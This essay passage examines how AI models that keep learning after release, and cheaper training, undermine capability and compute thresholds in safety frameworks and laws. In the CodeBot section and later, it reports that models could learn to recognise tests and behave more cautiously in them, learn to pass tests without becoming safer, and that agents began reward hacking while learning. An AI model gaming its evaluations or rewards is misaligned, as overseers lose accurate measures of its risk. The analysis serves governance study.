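METR made these judgements by comparing particular models with thresholds that Anthropic had set in advance. Most safety rules for advanced AI work similarly. A company or a government decides what would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and someone checks each new model against that standard, usually before release. This works best if customers use the model that was tested, and if only a few organisations can afford to build a dangerous one. More efficient learning could undermine both conditions.

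### What the rules measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules, has four thresholds. A system reaches one of them if it could do any of the following:

- help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- carry out serious sabotage inside an organisation that relies on it heavily
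- automate the work of a large, top-level research team, or dramatically speed it up

None of the four thresholds depends on the amount of training computation, how much data a system needs or whether it keeps learning after release. Learning efficiency affects the last one indirectly. It can be reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain would be 81-fold. A big jump in compute efficiency could therefore count if AI systems had helped to find it, but not if people had found it alone. In that case, the resulting system might still reach one of the other thresholds.

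OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also based on abilities, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other possible dangers that OpenAI is still studying, including "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", the OpenAI category closest to learning after release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, uses "critical capability levels".

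Lawmakers have relied more on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company complies with these laws, so unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on their compute thresholds.

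A developer can calculate a model's training computation before the model exists but can't test its abilities until later. But computation is a rough guide to danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025) that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. They think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

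Computation is an even worse guide to what a model learns later. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. The researchers who put missing biology back into filtered models trained 6.9 billion weights on about 300 million tokens, so they needed

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

That is about one 800,000th of the EU figure. A model could learn a dangerous subject after release without noticeably changing its total.

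### When the tested model keeps learning

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights kept changing after release. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

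Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software and gives only limited help with known security flaws. Over the next six months, it could become more dangerous without anyone intending it. Security researchers discuss flaws with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting flaws as a result. Users who complain about a refusal usually turn out to be honest, so it learns to give in when people complain. It might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Its safety training could also fade, because later learning changes the same weights.

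The Initiative distinguishes this from a chatbot's stored memory, which people can more easily correct. The difference matters for repairing a system, but less for testing one. The coding agent that kept notes on fixing bugs began refusing far fewer harmful requests, although its weights stayed the same. Testing it with an empty memory would have missed the change.

Cursor already updates one of its coding models several times a day, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* by the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025). He argues that a model that keeps learning could gain new abilities or return to behaviour that its developer had removed. If every customer's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users. A pharmaceutical company's copy, for example, might gradually become more useful for making a biological weapon without anyone at the company noticing.

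Deciding who is responsible for harm would also be harder. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent may not know how to detect the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls that copy. Some reformers want to regulate AI companies' practices instead of individual models, but he thinks this could run into the same problem, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work.

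### How a model could outgrow its test

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A new model completes 40% and goes on sale without them. Each week, it learns to do 4% of the tasks it still fails. After *t* weeks, its score is

$$1 - 0.60 \times 0.96^{t}$$

It crosses the threshold in the fifth week. The table compares it with two other models that also scored 40% at release but learn at different speeds.

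| Share of failed tasks learned each week | Time to reach 50% | Score after 13 weeks | Score after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36 weeks | 44% | 47% |
| 4% | 4.5 weeks | 65% | 79% |
| 12% | 1.4 weeks | 89% | 98% |

Real learning would be less regular, and most customers would never give a model practice at hacking. But the release test can't distinguish between these three models.

The regulator could leave a safety margin by requiring a lower score at release. If it tests models every 26 weeks, the slowest learner can safely score up to 43% at release. The model that learns 4% a week would have to score 15% or less, even with tests every 13 weeks. With tests every 26 weeks, no margin would be enough for that model, because even if it started at zero, it would reach 65% by the next test.

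Anthropic reports on the risks of all its publicly released models every three to six months. It promises an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but a public model might improve through use without a new release. For models used inside the company, Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of finding that one could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. That rule could apply to a model that became more dangerous by learning.

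An early version of Anthropic's policy also called for a margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its methods couldn't confidently predict how large that margin needed to be. It would probably be even harder to predict what millions of customers might teach a model.

### The cost of keeping up

More frequent testing can lead to worse tests. Anthropic once finished a round of testing three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted to improve the quality, and it then extended the interval to six months so that they wouldn't have to rush. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence on 18 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and the company took two weeks to confirm it. The fastest learner in the table would have crossed its threshold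 in less time.

Separate copies would multiply the cost of testing. Running Astra through the ARC-AGI-3 games cost $19,000 with the better harness. At that price, testing a thousand customers' copies once a month would cost $228 million a year. Regulators could test a sample, but they might miss a copy that had learned something dangerous.

A model that learns from everything will also learn from its tests. The Oxford Initiative worries that it would learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. Testers could avoid much of this problem by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards, as long as nothing from the test reached the original.

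Regulators could instead monitor how models behave in use. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each customer's copy would raise serious privacy concerns. Monitoring also takes computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The Oxford Initiative suggests limiting how much a model may differ from the version that passed the tests, with an automatic retest if it exceeds the limit. A strict limit would prevent useful as well as harmful learning, and a loose one might allow a small change with serious effects. Developers could also log what the model learned, or build the model so that later learning couldn't change the parts responsible for safety. The Initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to check the internal features behind a model's refusals after every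 batch of updates, but current methods for finding such features assume that the model isn't changing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) propose putting a learning agent through a long series of simulated sessions before release, then training another model to predict how the agent's behaviour will change. This would test how the agent is likely to behave later as well as how it behaves at the start. But they acknowledge that tiny differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour, in which case the predictions would fail.

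A more direct approach is to test learning itself. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an AI system gains from experience, separately from what it could already do. The systems tested often relied too heavily on what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems with specially designed memories did worse than ones that kept earlier experience in their input.

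According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a higher score right after practice shows lasting learning only if the gain survives delay and unrelated work, carries over to new tasks, and remains open to revision when circumstances change. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of an already capable model, points out that testers also need the original version for comparison.

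Testers could judge danger by giving a model a fixed amount of hacking practice and measuring how much it improves. The result would help them decide which row of the table the model belongs in, and so how often to test it. But they would be deliberately creating a model that is better at hacking, and would have to keep it secure. A good public test of learning would also give companies a score to try to raise.

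If an agent stores its lessons as text, people can also look for bad lessons as they form. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes cases where agents began reward hacking as they learned, finding ways to score well without doing the task properly.

### Who gains from more efficient learning

Compute thresholds also assume that building a dangerous system takes resources that few organisations have. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes two ways better sample efficiency would change this. The access effect is that more organisations can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each organisation can achieve more with the data it already has.

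In a hypothetical example, a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its training data grows tenfold, and models become dangerous at a score of 70. Someone then publishes a method that learns as much from one token as the old method learned from a hundred.

| Developer | Training tokens | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 1 billion | 30 | 50 |
| Medium-sized company | 100 billion | 50 | 70 |
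| Leading company | 10 trillion | 70 | 90 |

The medium-sized company can now build a dangerous model, while the leading company can build one with abilities nobody has seen before. So the leader still needs the closest supervision, but the medium-sized company needs supervision too.

Tucker and colleagues use deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of people, to show how data requirements affect misuse. Few people could be targets if making a deepfake took thousands of hours of video, but a system from 2019 needed as few as 32 frames. Defenders also benefit from efficient learning, since they can use a program that finds security flaws just as attackers can. The overall effect on misuse therefore depends on whether attack or defence gains more. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, think leading companies could use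 their better models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they think biology may strongly favour the attacker.

Pilz and colleagues apply the same two effects to the cost of training computation, which falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A new ability spreads to many smaller groups some time after a leading company discovers it. Heim and Pilz call this interval the critical period, and governments can use it to prepare defences if the company warns them.

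Past trends give a rough idea of how long this period might be. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, and the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, these trends halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $1 million after about five and a half years. Better algorithms alone would cut the necessary computation to a tenth in two and a half years, so a fixed legal threshold for computation would miss more and more models that are as capable as those it originally covered. These rates come from image recognition and older chips, so they may not hold for language models.

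### Whether a gaming card could be enough

Byrnes expects a much more sudden change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that brain-like AI will be able to run businesses by itself after training with a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of the 2022 level is roughly 10²² at most, far below the legal thresholds. If a gaming card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, one card could do that much training in about three years, and a hundred cards could do it in about 12 days.

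Knoche replies that better sample efficiency usually requires extra computation, as it did in most of the experiments with limited data. He thinks training human-level AI will take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best gaming card can provide. Using the three-year figure above, that would be about 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU threshold. He therefore expects limits on training computation to stay useful. He is less sure about limits on running a finished model, which might fit on a gaming card, although he doubts it could improve itself much further there.

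The experiments so far mostly support Knoche, but they used variations on known methods. Byrnes's estimate is about a method no one has discovered yet, so these experiments can't show that he is wrong. But he derives his estimate mainly from his views on how much computation the brain does, so it is a weak basis for assuming that cheap training will arrive.

His argument gives governments little reason to abandon compute thresholds, because a threshold could still be useful if Knoche is right. No practical threshold would stop the development he describes. If he is right, so many groups could train such a system that knowing where every large data centre is would help only slightly. He thinks the crucial discoveries will come from researchers who publish small experiments, and that governments are very unlikely to regulate them. He also worries that campaigns against language models could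 benefit researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful.

### How quickly open models catch up

Capabilities can also spread without a new learning method. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that models anyone can download were only four months behind the best models with private weights.

That is far shorter than the five and a half years in the cost example. One reason is that when a developer gives away a model's weights, others don't have to pay to train it. Patel argues that those developers keep up because rivals can copy much of the data behind recent progress by asking a leading model questions and training on its answers, which is called distillation. Distillation doesn't reveal how the leading company designed its network or adjusted its training, so Patel thinks rivals would take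 longer to catch up if those things mattered most.

This is plausible, but a short gap is only indirect evidence for it, because rivals also read the same research, hire from the same companies and sometimes make discoveries of their own. Patel's argument also applies only to models that outsiders can use, since nobody can start distilling a model until it is available. A company that keeps its best model private may have a longer lead than public test scores suggest.

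If Patel is right, a model's need for many examples offers little lasting protection against misuse, because once one company has paid for the examples, others can copy the results. Current procedures may also be too slow. A four-month gap is about as long as the interval between Anthropic's risk reports, so people might be able to download a model with a dangerous ability around the time the company's next report describes that ability.

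A downloadable model also undermines both assumptions behind the rules. Users don't have to pay for the original training, and they can change the weights as soon as they have them. In the biology experiment, retraining took less than a day. Testers could account for this by trying to retrain a model for harmful purposes. They would have to do this before its developer releases the weights, because the developer can't take them back afterwards.
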